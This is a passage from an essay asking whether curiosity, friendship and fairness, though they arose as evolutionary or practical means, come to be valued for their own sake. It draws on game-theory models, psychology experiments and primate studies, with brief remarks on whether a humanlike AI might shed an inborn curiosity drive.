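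Taylor answered that boredom is also useful within a lifetime because it leads people to explore, which helps them find worthwhile things to do, show what they are capable of and make friends. She thought curiosity was partly innate but probably also partly learned.

Byrnes replied with the example of the fear of heights. The fear helps people avoid falls, but he thought they would have it even if they grew up somewhere it had no use. In his view, people are born with it because it was useful to their ancestors. Taylor wasn't fully persuaded, because toddlers are bad at avoiding falls on stairs and mountain climbers must work out which heights are actually dangerous. She had also heard that children aren't born afraid of snakes but easily learn that fear from other people, while they don't easily learn to fear flowers.

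Byrnes is right to distinguish between something being useful to a person and it existing because that person found it useful. The evidence about newborns and exploring animals also supports his view of where curiosity starts. But Taylor seems right that an inborn drive can change with experience. Alan and Mumcu's *Nurturing Childhood Curiosity to Enhance Learning* evaluated a randomised programme in which teachers spent a school year encouraging children's curiosity, mainly in science lessons. The study measured curiosity by making children feel they were missing information and then recording how strongly they wanted it. The programme increased curiosity on this measure.

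That doesn't show that the children became curious because curiosity was useful to them. *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition* proposes that gaining knowledge is itself rewarding, so each discovery strengthens the habit of looking for more. On this account, a child who enjoys finding out about volcanoes becomes keener to find out more, even without noticing any further benefit. The reward would then have strengthened an interest that was never a means in the child's own mind. Other interests, like that of Allport's student, surely do begin as means.

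Curiosity is probably partly inborn and partly learned, but the inborn part matters more to the argument about discarding desires. If people learned curiosity only as a way to get food and friends, it would be much more natural to ask whether it still worked.

### Would a person want the drive replaced?

Byrnes also suggested giving a very capable but otherwise humanlike AI an inborn drive of boredom during its "childhood" and letting that drive fade to zero, because the AI would eventually learn strategies that did the same job better and more flexibly. Taylor agreed that such instincts help most at the beginning of life. She added that it wouldn't obviously be a big problem for human values if an AI replaced its curiosity with learned strategies.

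A mind could plausibly be built to seek useful information without feeling curious. It could estimate how useful a piece of information was likely to be, including the chance of surprising benefits, and investigate whenever that was worth the effort. Human curiosity is a rough guide to what is worth knowing. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of lightning, which people long explained with stories about Thor. Students often find the mathematical explanation dull, although it has far more practical value.

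Suppose the woman who reads about glaciers could trade her curiosity for a reliable habit of finding out whatever would help with her other goals. If she valued curiosity only as a means, she should accept, since the habit would serve those goals better. But she would stop reading about glaciers, because nothing else she wants depends on them. She would presumably see that as a loss and refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument about machines that also supports her refusal. They think a mind that already investigates things for practical reasons would see no point in adding the joy of discovery, just as a person wouldn't take a pill to make opening car doors delightful. That mind would judge the offer by what it cares about now. The woman can judge her offer the same way, and she already cares about understanding glaciers. They think an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace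 it, unless the AI prefers to investigate in an emotional way. They also say that people tend to endorse their own enjoyment of curiosity.

She might still accept a smaller change. *Real or bogus* measured curiosity by whether people would pay to learn which lottery had determined their winnings, even though knowing couldn't affect the amount. About 55 per cent would, and the more curious participants did worse on a quiz about computer security. If the woman kept opening suspicious emails out of curiosity, she could reasonably want to lose that urge and keep her interest in glaciers. Both might come from the same inborn drive, so their origin wouldn't explain why she wanted to keep only one.

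People might give up boredom more readily, because it is unpleasant. A worker on an assembly line could sensibly take a pill that made the shift feel interesting. But many people would refuse to take it for life if it left them content to play one level of one video game forever, because they want their lives to contain more than one thing. Not everyone would refuse, though. One of Yudkowsky's readers saw no reason to turn down a future of pure pleasure once everybody's duties to others were done.

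## Friendship

Friends usually aren't relatives, so Hamilton's rule can't explain why people help them. The rule multiplies the benefit to the recipient by relatedness, which is close to 0 between friends, so selection should oppose almost any help that reduces the helper's own reproduction. Yet *Herding Friends in Similarity-Based Architecture of Social Networks* points out that people in every society form lasting bonds with non-relatives who aren't their mates. In most evolutionary explanations of these bonds, the helpers got something back. This makes friendship look more like a means than parental love does, because people can and do help each other in order to get something in return.

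### When it pays to return a favour

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that selection can favour helping a non-relative who will probably return the help, which he called reciprocal altruism. The helper must give up little compared with what the recipient gains. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* lists two more of his conditions, that the two individuals are likely to meet again and that they trust each other.

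*Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes a simple model that shows how likely another meeting has to be. In each round, two players decide at the same time whether to help each other. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player b, which is larger than c. If both help, each gains b − c, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper loses c and the other gains b. In a single round, a player does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does.

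Now suppose that after every round there is a probability w of another one. Both players use a strategy called tit for tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying whatever the other player did last. They will help each other in every round. The second round happens with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on, so each player can expect to gain

(b − c)(1 + w + w² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − w)

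A player who never helps gains the benefit b from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. Returning favours is therefore better when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, where c is what a helper gives up each round and w is the chance of meeting again. This simplifies to w > c/b. If b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of meeting again must be more than one third. With w = 1/2, the cooperator expects 4 and the defector 3, but with w = 1/4 the cooperator expects only about 2.7.

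Trivers thought selection had given people feelings that regulate exchange, such as liking, gratitude, sympathy and guilt, so they needn't work out whether each favour will be repaid. But if these feelings exist to secure repayment, we would expect them to depend at least roughly on the balance of favours, and to cool when a friend is no longer likely to repay.

### Friends who don't keep accounts

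In *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships*, the psychologists Clark and Mills (1979) distinguish two kinds of relationship. In an exchange relationship, people give a benefit because they have received one or expect one back. In a communal relationship, they give it because the other person needs it. Clark and Mills tested the distinction with 96 male and 80 female students. In the first experiment, when the other person returned a favour, students who wanted an exchange relationship liked that person more, while those who wanted a communal relationship liked that person less.

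In what appears to be the second experiment in *Reactions to a Request for a Benefit in Communal and Exchange Relationships* (1977), each student worked on a vocabulary task while a television monitor showed another woman doing a similar one. Some students heard that she was married with a child, lived far from the university and would later discuss their different interests with them. Others heard that she was new, knew few people and would discuss interests they had in common, which suggested a possible friendship. The woman then either helped the student with her task or didn't, and either asked her for a point or didn't.

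When the woman had helped, students who expected an exchange relationship liked her more if she asked for a point in return, and students who expected a communal one liked her less. When she hadn't helped, asking made the first group like her less and, contrary to the study's prediction, didn't make the second group like her more. So possible friends didn't like her more just for making a request, but they disliked a request that seemed to be for repayment. She asked for only one point, though, and none of these people were friends yet.

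Studies of actual friends suggest the same. *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2009) describes one in which pairs did a joint task for a reward they could split equally or by contribution. Strangers typically used pens of different colours, which let them see who had done what, and friends generally didn't. *Keeping Track of Needs and Inputs of Friends and Strangers* (Clark, Mills and Corcoran, 1989) reports how often people looked at lights that never actually changed. When a change would have meant that the other person had made a large contribution to a joint task, people looked more often if that person was a stranger. When it would have meant that the other person needed help, which the participant couldn't give, they looked more often if that person was a friend.

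People also act on such needs. *Recipient's Mood, Relationship Type, and Helping* (Clark, Powell and colleagues, 1987) found that students helped another person more if the researchers had led them to want a communal relationship, and that these students helped even more when the person seemed sad. The paper also reports earlier studies in which people who wanted such a relationship kept track of the other's needs even when the other couldn't reciprocate. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a similar norm among the Maasai of East Africa. In a relationship they call osotua, a friend gives because the other is in need, and even mentioning repayment is crude.

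These findings don't exclude looser accounting. Kurzban allows in a blog post, *Who is your best friend's best friend?*, that people may keep track of what close friends give them while denying it. Such denials don't affect the pen and light experiments, which record what people do, but each experiment covers only a single task. If w is close to 1, even someone who cares only about returns can wait years for a favor to be returned, and has little reason to count who did more in one afternoon.

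It is harder to explain through repayment why people sit for weeks with a dying friend. Perhaps feelings that evolved for exchange are too crude to switch off when a friend can no longer repay, much like the taste for sugar. But illness and injury must have been common among human ancestors, so selection had many opportunities to favor people who stopped caring about such partners.

### The banker's paradox

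Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, think this was one of the most serious problems ancestral humans faced. They begin with the complaint that banks lend only to people who don't need the money, because those who need it most are the least likely to pay it back. An injured hunter-gatherer is in the same position, because her injury lowers w in the model above. If w falls from 0.9 to 0.2 while the benefit remains 3 and the cost 1, a partner who cares only about getting help in return should abandon her when help could save her life.

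Some people in trouble are still likely to return the help they receive. Holding out a branch to someone who is drowning takes little effort and quickly makes them a useful partner again, whereas nursing someone through a dangerous illness takes months of effort and may fail.

Tooby and Cosmides' solution is to become hard to replace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one companion brings you food worth 10 a month and another treats your wounds, which is worth 6. If the first died, other people would give you food worth 9, so you would lose 1. Nobody else can treat wounds, so if the second died, you would lose 6. It would make sense to take a greater risk to save the healer, although she gives you less. They conclude that selection would have made people want others to value them for their individuality, develop skills that those around them lack, and resent newcomers with the same talents.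 They support this with everyday observations, such as the habit of praising people as irreplaceable, and say they know of no experiments on these traits.

They also think valuing someone can be self-reinforcing. A friend who would find you hard to replace has a stake in your survival. That makes the friend valuable to you, so you gain a stake in their survival too. Two people who began with a slight preference for each other could end up willing to take large risks for each other.

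But this doesn't explain all the devotion that people show to friends. If the healer permanently loses the use of her hands, she no longer supplies anything rare, and Tooby and Cosmides accept that selection might then favour abandoning her. Being irreplaceable protects her only while she has a reasonable chance of being useful again.

### Allies in a quarrel

DeScioli and Kurzban suggest that people need friends largely because they get into conflicts, which the side with more supporters usually wins. Their simplest example is a game in which each of three players picks one of the others. If two pick each other, they get ½ each and the third gets −1. If no two pick each other, everyone gets 0. Tit for tat doesn't help when two good partners quarrel, because supporting one means harming the other.

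Even a generous ally is of little use if they would side with your opponent. This alliance hypothesis therefore predicts that people rank their friends, conceal the ranking, and prefer friends who rank them highly. DeScioli and Kurzban asked three groups of people to rank their ten closest friends, excluding relatives and romantic partners, and to describe each friendship. The table gives the average correlation between a friend's place in the ranking and four other things.

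| What the participant reported about the friend | 54 students | 49 people in a Philadelphia park | 182 people online |
|---|---|---|---|
| How highly the friend ranks the participant | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| How much they share secrets | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| How similar they are | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| How much the participant benefits | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In all three groups, how highly people thought a friend ranked them was still the best predictor after DeScioli and Kurzban controlled for the other answers. The researchers also asked people to divide 100 points among the ten friends by closeness. The students gave their best friend nearly a quarter of the points. All three groups spread the points more evenly when they imagined their friends would see the result.

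Participants were guessing how their friends ranked them, and someone who adores a friend may assume that the friend feels the same. *Best Friends* (DeScioli, Kurzban and colleagues, 2011) avoided this problem by using about 11 million profiles from MySpace, a social network on which users publicly ranked their friends. When a user's top two friends had ranked the user differently, the user's first choice was the one who had ranked the user higher 69 per cent of the time. The friend who lived closer came first only 56 per cent of the time, and a friend's popularity barely predicted who came first.

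The MySpace rankings were public, however, and users often asked each other for a higher place. Some people may have moved a friend up because that friend had ranked them highly. Two people who have spent years together also tend to rank each other first, whether or not either needs an ally. None of these studies changed how one friend ranked another and then measured the effect.

The evidence is nevertheless hard to explain with a theory based only on trade, which gives people no special reason to care about their friends' other friendships. It does less to distinguish the alliance hypothesis from the banker's paradox, since Tooby and Cosmides also advise choosing friends who would find you hard to replace. The two theories differ more clearly about jealousy. On Tooby and Cosmides's account, a healer has reason to worry if a second healer joins the group, even if all her friends still prefer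 her. The alliance hypothesis predicts that she will be jealous when a friend grows closer to someone with whom she herself quarrels, even if that person has none of her skills and the friend gives her as much as before.

Neither theory requires people to choose friends for strategic reasons. DeScioli says in Brandeis University's *Social media study shows how we choose friends* that the process isn't conscious and that people just feel closer to friends who rank them highly.

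### Why a friend should care more than it pays to

The economist Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason* (1988) goes further by explaining why selection could favour concern that doesn't depend on benefits. Suppose two friends each have a 1 in 5 chance of a crisis in which they will need a rescue. The rescue is worth 20 to the person in trouble and leaves the rescuer worse off by 5, and the rescued friend will never be able to repay it. If each can count on the other, each expects to gain 0.2 × 20 = 4 from being rescued and to lose 0.2 × 5 = 1 from rescuing the other, for a net gain of 3.

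When one of them is in trouble, the other would lose 5 by helping and get nothing back, so someone who cared only about returns would leave. Anyone who knew this about them would look for a better friend. A promise to stay wouldn't help, because they would have the same reason to break it. But someone who loves a friend, or would feel terrible about leaving, will stay even at a loss. If others can recognise this, they will choose that person, who can expect to do better than a fair-weather friend despite sometimes losing out by helping.

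An obvious objection is that faking devotion convincingly would be even better. In the example, someone who seemed devoted but left in a crisis would gain 4 and lose nothing, whereas a devoted friend gains only 3. If nobody could tell the two apart, selection would favour impostors until there were no devoted friends left to exploit.

Frank replies that people can often tell real friends from impostors, partly because faces and voices reveal emotions that are hard to fake. Tooby and Cosmides, who call the problem friendship mimicry, put more weight on what people do. They think we judge friends by how much they will sacrifice for each unit of benefit they give, and that this is why people remember who helped them in bad times. An impostor has to keep noticing chances to help and keep making sacrifices, perhaps for years, which uses up much of what the pretence was supposed to save.

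Checking also takes effort, so some impostors should survive. Suppose the effort of finding out reliably whether someone is devoted reduces a person's payoff by 1. A devoted person who checks, and befriends another devoted person, gains 3 − 1 = 2. If a fraction p of the population is devoted, a devoted person who doesn't check gains 3 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise, an average of 4p − 1. Checking is worthwhile when p is below 3/4, and impostors then find no one to exploit. When p is above 3/4, people stop checking and impostors do well. The population should therefore stay at about three quarters devoted. Frank also expected such a mixture, which at least fits the common experience of having both true and fair-weather friends.

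This reply seems to defeat the claim that pretence would always do as well. It is strongest when small troubles are common, because each one tests a friend, and weaker against a friend who passes every small test but fails the only large one. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that safe modern lives contain so few tests that people can have many warm acquaintances and still wonder whether anyone would stand by them.

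A harder case is a person whose concern is entirely sincere at first but fades as the illness drags on. Their face showed no sign of deceit because they were not deceiving anyone. Selection could have produced many people like this, so although Frank's argument makes it plausible that human concern outlasts its benefits, it does not establish by how much.

### An attitude that works only if it isn't a means

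Friendship differs from parental love and curiosity because friends examine each other's motives. A mother who looked after her baby only to have grandchildren might do it quite well if she judged correctly what would keep the baby alive, since the baby wouldn't examine her motives.

Suppose Tom visits Maya in hospital every day, and she learns that he regards the visits as insurance in case he falls ill himself. She has good reason to rely on him less, since he will presumably stop coming if her doctors say she won't recover. Tom wants her loyalty as much as anyone could, but he is less likely to get it than someone who simply cares about her.

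If Frank is right, calling friendship an instrumental value misdescribes the attitude that evolved. Friendship began as a means in the sense that it has an evolutionary function, but it served that function because people did not value it as a means. Friends would have been less likely to rescue an ancestor who treated them as tools.

Particular friendships can still begin as means in the planning sense. Tooby and Cosmides observe that people who keep meeting over business often feel a need to turn the relationship into something more. A man might be friendly to a colleague because he needs a lift to work, and years later drive across the country to be at the colleague's bedside. His friendliness began as a means to the lift, but his concern for the colleague came later and may never have been a means to anything.

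As with parental love, this leaves open whether friends ultimately want each other's good or their own peace of mind. Someone who stays only because leaving would make him miserable is also reliable. With either motive, a friend doesn't stay for what the other will do for him.

Whether someone should keep her friendships on reflection is a separate question from how people came to value friendship. If she stopped caring about her friends because friendship had once helped people survive, and from then on helped them only when it benefited her, they would have good reason to rely on her less. She would then lose some of the benefits that explain why people have friends.

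## Fairness

*A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) contrasts fairness with friendship and explains the two separately. Friendship makes people favour their friends, and someone with a spare concert ticket can give it to her best friend without wronging everyone else who would have liked it. Fairness often conflicts with such favouritism, because a person who has to divide something fairly may owe half of it to someone they dislike.

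People also have practical reasons to be fair. A builder who cheats his partners, for example, will soon lose them. This makes it hard to tell whether someone wants to be fair for its own sake or only wants the benefits of a good reputation. Much of the evidence comes from games in which strangers divide money.

### Two games about dividing money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets their share, and if she refuses, both get nothing. They play once. A responder who only wants money should accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who only wants money, and knows this about her, should offer as little as possible.

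Real players behave very differently. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) collects 875 offers from nine experiments. About 71 per cent of the offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. Responders often refused low offers. Large sums made little difference. In one Indonesian experiment, the players divided about three months' income, and 57 per cent of the offers were still between 40 and 50 per cent.

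A generous offer in this game may only be prudent, since a selfish proposer who expects a low offer to be refused will also offer a good share. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has to accept the division, so fear of refusal can't explain a generous offer.

Fehr and Schmidt explain such choices by assuming that some people dislike unequal outcomes, which they call inequity aversion. For two players, the formula is

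U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here x is a player's own money and y is the other player's. The weight α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α.

Suppose the sum is 10 and the responder's α is 1. If she accepts an offer of 3, the proposer keeps 7 and she is behind by 4, so her utility is 3 − 4 = −1. If she refuses, both players get nothing and her utility is 0, so she refuses. Accepting an offer of s gives her a utility of s − (10 − 2s) = 3s − 10, which is negative for any offer below 3.33. For any α, she refuses offers below 10α/(1 + 2α). This minimum is 2 if α is 1/3 and about 4.4 if α is 4, and it stays below 5 however large α is.

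A dictator who gives away 1 loses 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2β to her, where β is how much she dislikes each unit of being ahead. So she shares equally if β is above ½ and keeps everything if it is below. Fehr and Schmidt accept that some dictator experiments suggest that people's dislike of being ahead is more complicated than this.

The same preferences can produce very unfair results. In an experiment run in four countries, nine proposers competed to make a deal with one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting practically everything. The formula predicts this, because no single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome, and each would rather win the deal than lose it. Shaked disputed the analysis of these market games, and Fehr and Schmidt replied in its defense.

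The formula doesn't show where the dislike came from. A woman might have an α of 1 because she inherited a temperament, because her parents insisted on equal slices of cake, or because she has learned that people who accept bad deals get offered more of them. Fehr and Schmidt also leave out what a player thinks the other intended, though they agree that intentions matter. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment in which people refused unequal offers more often from a human than from a computer. They still refused many of the computer's offers, although accepting would have left no other person better off than they were, so a dislike of being behind someone else doesn't explain every refusal.

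### Why a partner who can leave gets half

Reciprocal altruism explains why two people might keep cooperating, but it does little to explain how they should divide what they produce. Someone offered 1 out of 10 should still take it if the only alternative is nothing. Baumard and colleagues think fairness evolved because people could usually work with somebody else.

Suppose two people can produce 10 together, and one of them proposes how to divide it. If the other refuses, she has to find a new partner and loses c in the search. In the next encounter she is equally likely to be the proposer or the responder, and the two shares add up to 10, so she can expect 5 on average whatever the usual division is. Refusing is therefore worth 5 − c, and she should turn down anything less. If she would lose 4 by searching, the proposer needs to offer her only 1. If she would lose 2, he has to offer 3,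 and if she would lose 0.5, he has to offer 4.5.

Peter DeScioli describes simulations by André and Baumard in which offers approached an equal split as the penalty for switching partners approached zero. Baumard and colleagues also cite simulations by Chiang in which fairness emerged once individuals could choose whom to deal with.

The equal chance of either role is essential, because the freedom to leave protects people only if they have good prospects elsewhere. Suppose responders always remain responders, and everyone currently offers 5. Refusing is worth 5 − c, because the next offer will be 5 and finding it costs c. Proposers can therefore cut their offers to 5 − c. Once they all do, refusing is worth 5 − 2c, and offers keep falling until they reach zero.

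In experiments with one proposer and several competing responders, the average offer fell to 15 per cent after five rounds, and 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept nothing. Debove, André and Baumard acknowledge in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015) that people who compete to be chosen in such experiments become too generous or too selfish. Baumard and colleagues answer that equal division evolves among people whose opportunities outside the deal are equal.

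Whether ancestral humans were in that position is uncertain. Baumard and colleagues rely on reports about recent hunter-gatherers, such as the Chenchu of India. A Chenchu man who quarrelled with his group could usually join two or three others, but one with a reputation for selfishness might find no group that would keep him. These reports are good evidence that people could leave, but we can infer less from them about whether a weak hunter had the same prospects as a strong one.

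The theory also covers unequal contributions. If one person puts in three units of effort and the other puts in one, the first could have taken the smaller role in three other projects. She should therefore get three times as much, or 7.5 out of 10. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* points out that rival models, which explain fairness by factors such as empathy, spite or errors in learning, have dealt only with equal shares. Nobody knows whether they can explain why people reward effort.

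### From calculating to caring

The risk of losing partners gives people a reason to be fair only when someone might find out. Baumard and colleagues propose that fairness evolved in two stages. At first, people shared equally for selfish reasons, calculating that cheats would lose partners. Then competition to be chosen as a partner favoured people who cared about fairness for its own sake.

For the second stage, Baumard and colleagues rely on much the same argument as Frank: Ann, who values fairness, is a safer partner than Bob, who is fair only when it benefits him. They add that Bob's way of life is risky, because gossip about a single mistake can reach everyone he might work with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob gains 2 each time he cheats and loses 100 in future partnerships if he is exposed. Cheating benefits him only when the chance of exposure is below 2 per cent, so he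 must repeatedly tell a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk, an estimate Ann doesn't have to make.

For this to work, people must be able to recognise someone like Ann and want to work with her. Baumard and colleagues cite a study in which 122 pupils played an anonymous dictator game and their classmates guessed how much each had given, with better accuracy than chance. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, had people choose between partners. When two partners were equally fair, people typically chose the richer one, but they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one. This preference was stronger when a partner's wealth was likely to change, as you would expect if people were thinking about what they would get.

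If the two-stage story is right, people at the first stage treated fairness as a means to keeping partners, whereas parental love need never have been a means in any parent's mind. But that doesn't mean that a descendant born disposed to hate cheating ever valued fairness merely as a means herself. The first stage is also speculative. There is no fossil evidence of such calculation, and the case for it is mainly that the theory requires people to have chosen partners before caring about fairness could benefit them.

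### Markets, punishment and local rules

DeScioli's main objection is that people's judgements of fairness don't follow supply and demand. Many think it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. He also imagines three women who find treasure that takes two people to carry. Annie and Betty can carry 8 million dollars' worth, Annie and Cathy 6 million, and Betty and Cathy 4 million. In the stable bargain, a woman who does the work gets the same amount whoever her partner is, which is 5 million for Annie, 3 million for Betty and 1 million for Cathy. If Annie and Cathy do the work, Cathy gets a sixth of what they carry, partly because of how much Betty could have carried.

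It is hard to believe that anyone would consider this fair. The objection seems to rule out the idea that people judge a division by working out everyone's alternatives. It counts less against the idea that selection, acting where alternatives were roughly equal, left people with a fairly simple preference for equal or proportional shares.

Another difficulty is that unfairness makes people angry. Cova, Deonna and Sander argue, in a commentary on Baumard and colleagues, that a moral sense which evolved through leaving bad partners should work mainly through contempt and disgust, because these make people keep away, while anger makes them want to punish. If people punish to restore fairness, as Baumard and colleagues think, their anger should depend mostly on the damage. But Cova found that people were angrier at someone who intended harm and caused none than at someone who meant well and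 caused a disaster. Punishment probably had a larger role in the evolution of fairness than Baumard and colleagues think.

The anthropologist Michael Alvard doubts that choosing partners always leads to fair rules. In Dominica, where he works, fishing crews pay for fuel out of their earnings, then give one share each to the boat's owner, the motor's owner and every crew member. A fisherman who insists on another rule will find nobody to fish with, even if his rule is fairer. A rule can therefore last because it is common, and Alvard thinks competition between groups may be necessary to explain why fair rules spread. In this case people would inherit the rule from their culture, whatever they inherit genetically.

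Refusing a low offer may express spite rather than a love of fairness. A responder who turns down 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to make the proposer 8 poorer, as a spiteful person would. In Forber and Smead's model (*The evolution of fairness through spite*, 2014), fair play is more likely to evolve when individuals direct harm disproportionately at those who play differently from themselves, but spite evolves along with it.

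Modellers are still trying to explain the basic facts. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, point out that proposers usually offer more than the least that responders would accept, and that critics have faulted earlier models for explaining the data poorly and lacking biological realism. Their simulated agents live in groups and clusters of groups, loosely modelled on hunter-gatherers. The gap between offers and minimums counts against the calculation with 5 − c, where the two are equal. But a selfish proposer who was unsure of the responder's minimum would also leave a margin, so the gap doesn't prove that proposers are generous.

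### Monkeys and cucumbers

If other primates dislike getting less than their partners, the trait may be much older than human bargaining. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* describes the best-known evidence, a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal. Two capuchin monkeys in neighbouring cages each exchanged a token for food. When both got cucumber, they generally cooperated. When one got a grape, which capuchins like much better, the other sometimes refused the cucumber or stopped exchanging tokens.

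The earlier study tested only five monkeys, and later results were mixed. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) includes five capuchin studies of 5 to 15 monkeys each. Two found inequity aversion, two didn't, and one found it only in some conditions.

A monkey might refuse cucumber simply because it has seen a grape and hoped to get it. To test this, many experimenters held up the better food without giving it to the partner, or put it in an empty cage. Ritov and colleagues combined the original data from 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. The table shows their main estimates converted to odds ratios, where 1 means no change and 2 means the odds of a refusal doubled.

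| What changed | Odds of refusing multiplied by | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| The partner got a better deal | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| The animal saw better food, whoever got it | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| The partner got the better food, compared with the animal only seeing it | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

The first result isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The last comparison is the most informative because the animal sees better food in both cases. It provides no evidence that the partner getting the better food matters, which fits disappointment better than a dislike of inequality.

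The data don't rule out inequity aversion in a particular species or in other tasks. Ritov and colleagues left out dog studies, which often report it but measure behaviour differently. They also couldn't get the data for seven eligible studies, though only one of those had found the effect.

The task may also be a poor test. As *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out, a person who refuses an ultimatum offer makes the outcome more equal, whereas an animal that refuses its food makes it less equal. Suppose cucumber is worth 1 to a monkey, a grape is worth 3, and α is 1. The monkey's utility is 1 − 2 = −1 if it eats the cucumber and 0 − 3 = −3 if it refuses. A monkey following Fehr and Schmidt's formula would therefore eat the cucumber however much it disliked being behind.

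Animals can also reach fair-looking outcomes without caring about fairness. Cleaner wrasse are small fish that eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but they would rather eat the clients' protective mucus. A client that can reach several cleaners swims away from one that cheats by eating mucus. Redouan Bshary and Nichola Raihani say that all the cleaners end up giving these clients about the same quality of service, even though each client only has to notice when it gets less than it expected. Partner choice may therefore be enough to produce fair behaviour, but something more must explain why humans came to care about fairness. Warneken raises a similar problem in *From partner choice to equity* and adds that human fairness can put a person's need above what they have earned.

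### What children and societies share

Human children react to inequality as well as to disappointment. Ritov and colleagues report that in every culture researchers have studied, children as young as four will give something up to reject a division that leaves them with less than another child. By middle childhood, they also tend to prefer equal divisions when they divide things themselves.

This makes a purely local origin unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the preference is inborn, because by four most children have heard a great deal about sharing. Kristen Dunfield and Valerie Kuhlmeier note that children reliably help others from about 18 months but that sharing is one of the last kinds of kindness to develop. Experiments also suggest that spite drives some children's refusals. A child who protests at getting two sweets when her brother gets four may simply hate losing. Protesting when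 she gets four and he gets two would be better evidence that she cares about fairness.

Adults differ considerably about what is fair, even when they have the same information. Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden describe experiments in which players first earn money by producing something, at a price set by chance, and then divide the total. Suppose Ana makes 30 items that sell for 1 each, and Ben makes 10 that sell for 5. They have earned 80 between them, and people could reasonably defend three ways of dividing it:

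- Equal shares give each of them 40.
- Shares by output give Ana 60 and Ben 20.
- Shares by earnings give Ana 30 and Ben 50.

A substantial share of players follows each principle in these experiments, and 20 to 30 per cent choose the last one, which rewards luck. Cappelen and Tungodden think this is a problem for Baumard and colleagues, who suppose that everyone has the same underlying sense of fairness.

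Countries differ too. Fehr and Schmidt mention that responders in Slovenia and the United States refused significantly more offers than those in Japan and Israel. *Gene–culture interaction and the evolution of the human sense of fairness* holds that culture and social learning strongly influence the sense of fairness. A reasonable guess is that people everywhere readily come to care about fair shares, and learn much of what counts as fair from those around them. The disagreements within a single experiment suggest that temperament or personal experience matters as well.

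### Fairness when nobody will know

People are fairer when it helps their reputation. Bshary and Raihani cite experiments in which people cooperated more when they could gain prestige, and others in which a picture of eyes made them more generous, though researchers dispute the second result. According to *Ultimatum game*, an encyclopedia article, Mongolian proposers tend to offer equal shares even though they know that responders almost always accept very unequal ones, so fear of refusal can't explain their offers. Some researchers think that these proposers value their reputation more than the money, but they would make the same offers if they simply thought an equal division was right.

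Anonymous games separate these motives better. Baumard and colleagues say that experiments have consistently found that most people respect others' interests in anonymous situations, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Some players may not quite believe that nobody will find out. In ordinary life, people can rarely be sure that an encounter will have no consequences, and a feeling that evolved under those conditions might persist in a laboratory. But a player who sincerely believes that nobody will know, and shares the money anyway, isn't sharing to improve her reputation.

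The psychiatrist George Ainslie offers another way in which private fairness could be a means. People know that they are prone to temptation, so they treat each choice as evidence about what they will do next time. A man who cheats when nobody is looking has reason to expect that he'll do it again and eventually be caught. By being fair in private, he keeps his trust in himself. This may well describe how many people resist temptation, but it can't explain why a dying man would tell his lawyer to repay an old business partner who never noticed the debt, since the dying man has no future temptations to worry about.

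Apparent generosity may also be a wish to avoid disappointing people. Many of us would give a few coins to a collector who asked, but would rather cross the street before she does. A version of the dictator game can test for this by letting a player either divide 10 as usual or take 9 and leave quietly, in which case the other person gets nothing and never learns that there was anything to share. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, nobody should leave. A player who doesn't mind being ahead does better by keeping all 10, and one who does mind would rather keep 9 and hand over the remaining 1. Anyone who leaves is giving up 1 to avoid something else, such as the other person knowing that she refused to share. If she would have given 3 had she stayed, wanting the other person to have the money would not have been her only reason.

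Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues suggest studying people who have received a benefit they don't deserve and can hide it or disclose it. They predict that if people decide by a genuine moral sense, the proportion who disclose will stay the same even when disclosing costs money. This test seems too strict. A person can value honesty or fairness for its own sake and still give some of it up when they would otherwise lose a lot, as people do with sleep, friendship and most other things they care about.

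### One habit with several origins

Rosa owns a café and divides the tips every Friday by the hours each person worked. She is careful partly because she knows her waiters would leave if she cheated them, and partly because she would hate to cheat them. So she values fairness as a means and as an end, and on an ordinary Friday both motives lead her to divide the tips the same way.

If she tried to filter her values by origin, she would have to decide which origin to examine. Natural selection may have made her quick to resent unequal treatment. When she was small, her mother made her cut the cake and take the last slice. Her first employer kept some of the tips and lost his best staff, which taught her that fairness is good for business. She picked up the rule about hours from other cafés. Some of these influences began as means in somebody's mind and some probably didn't, and she couldn't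 say how much each contributes to what she feels on a Friday.

Suppose a café owner sells her café and, after everyone has gone, finds a jar of uncounted tips. She is moving abroad and will never employ anyone again, so she no longer has a business reason to share the money. If she still spends the afternoon finding out where to send each waiter's share, she has another reason, and she can see that it still applies without knowing where it came from.

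## Beauty

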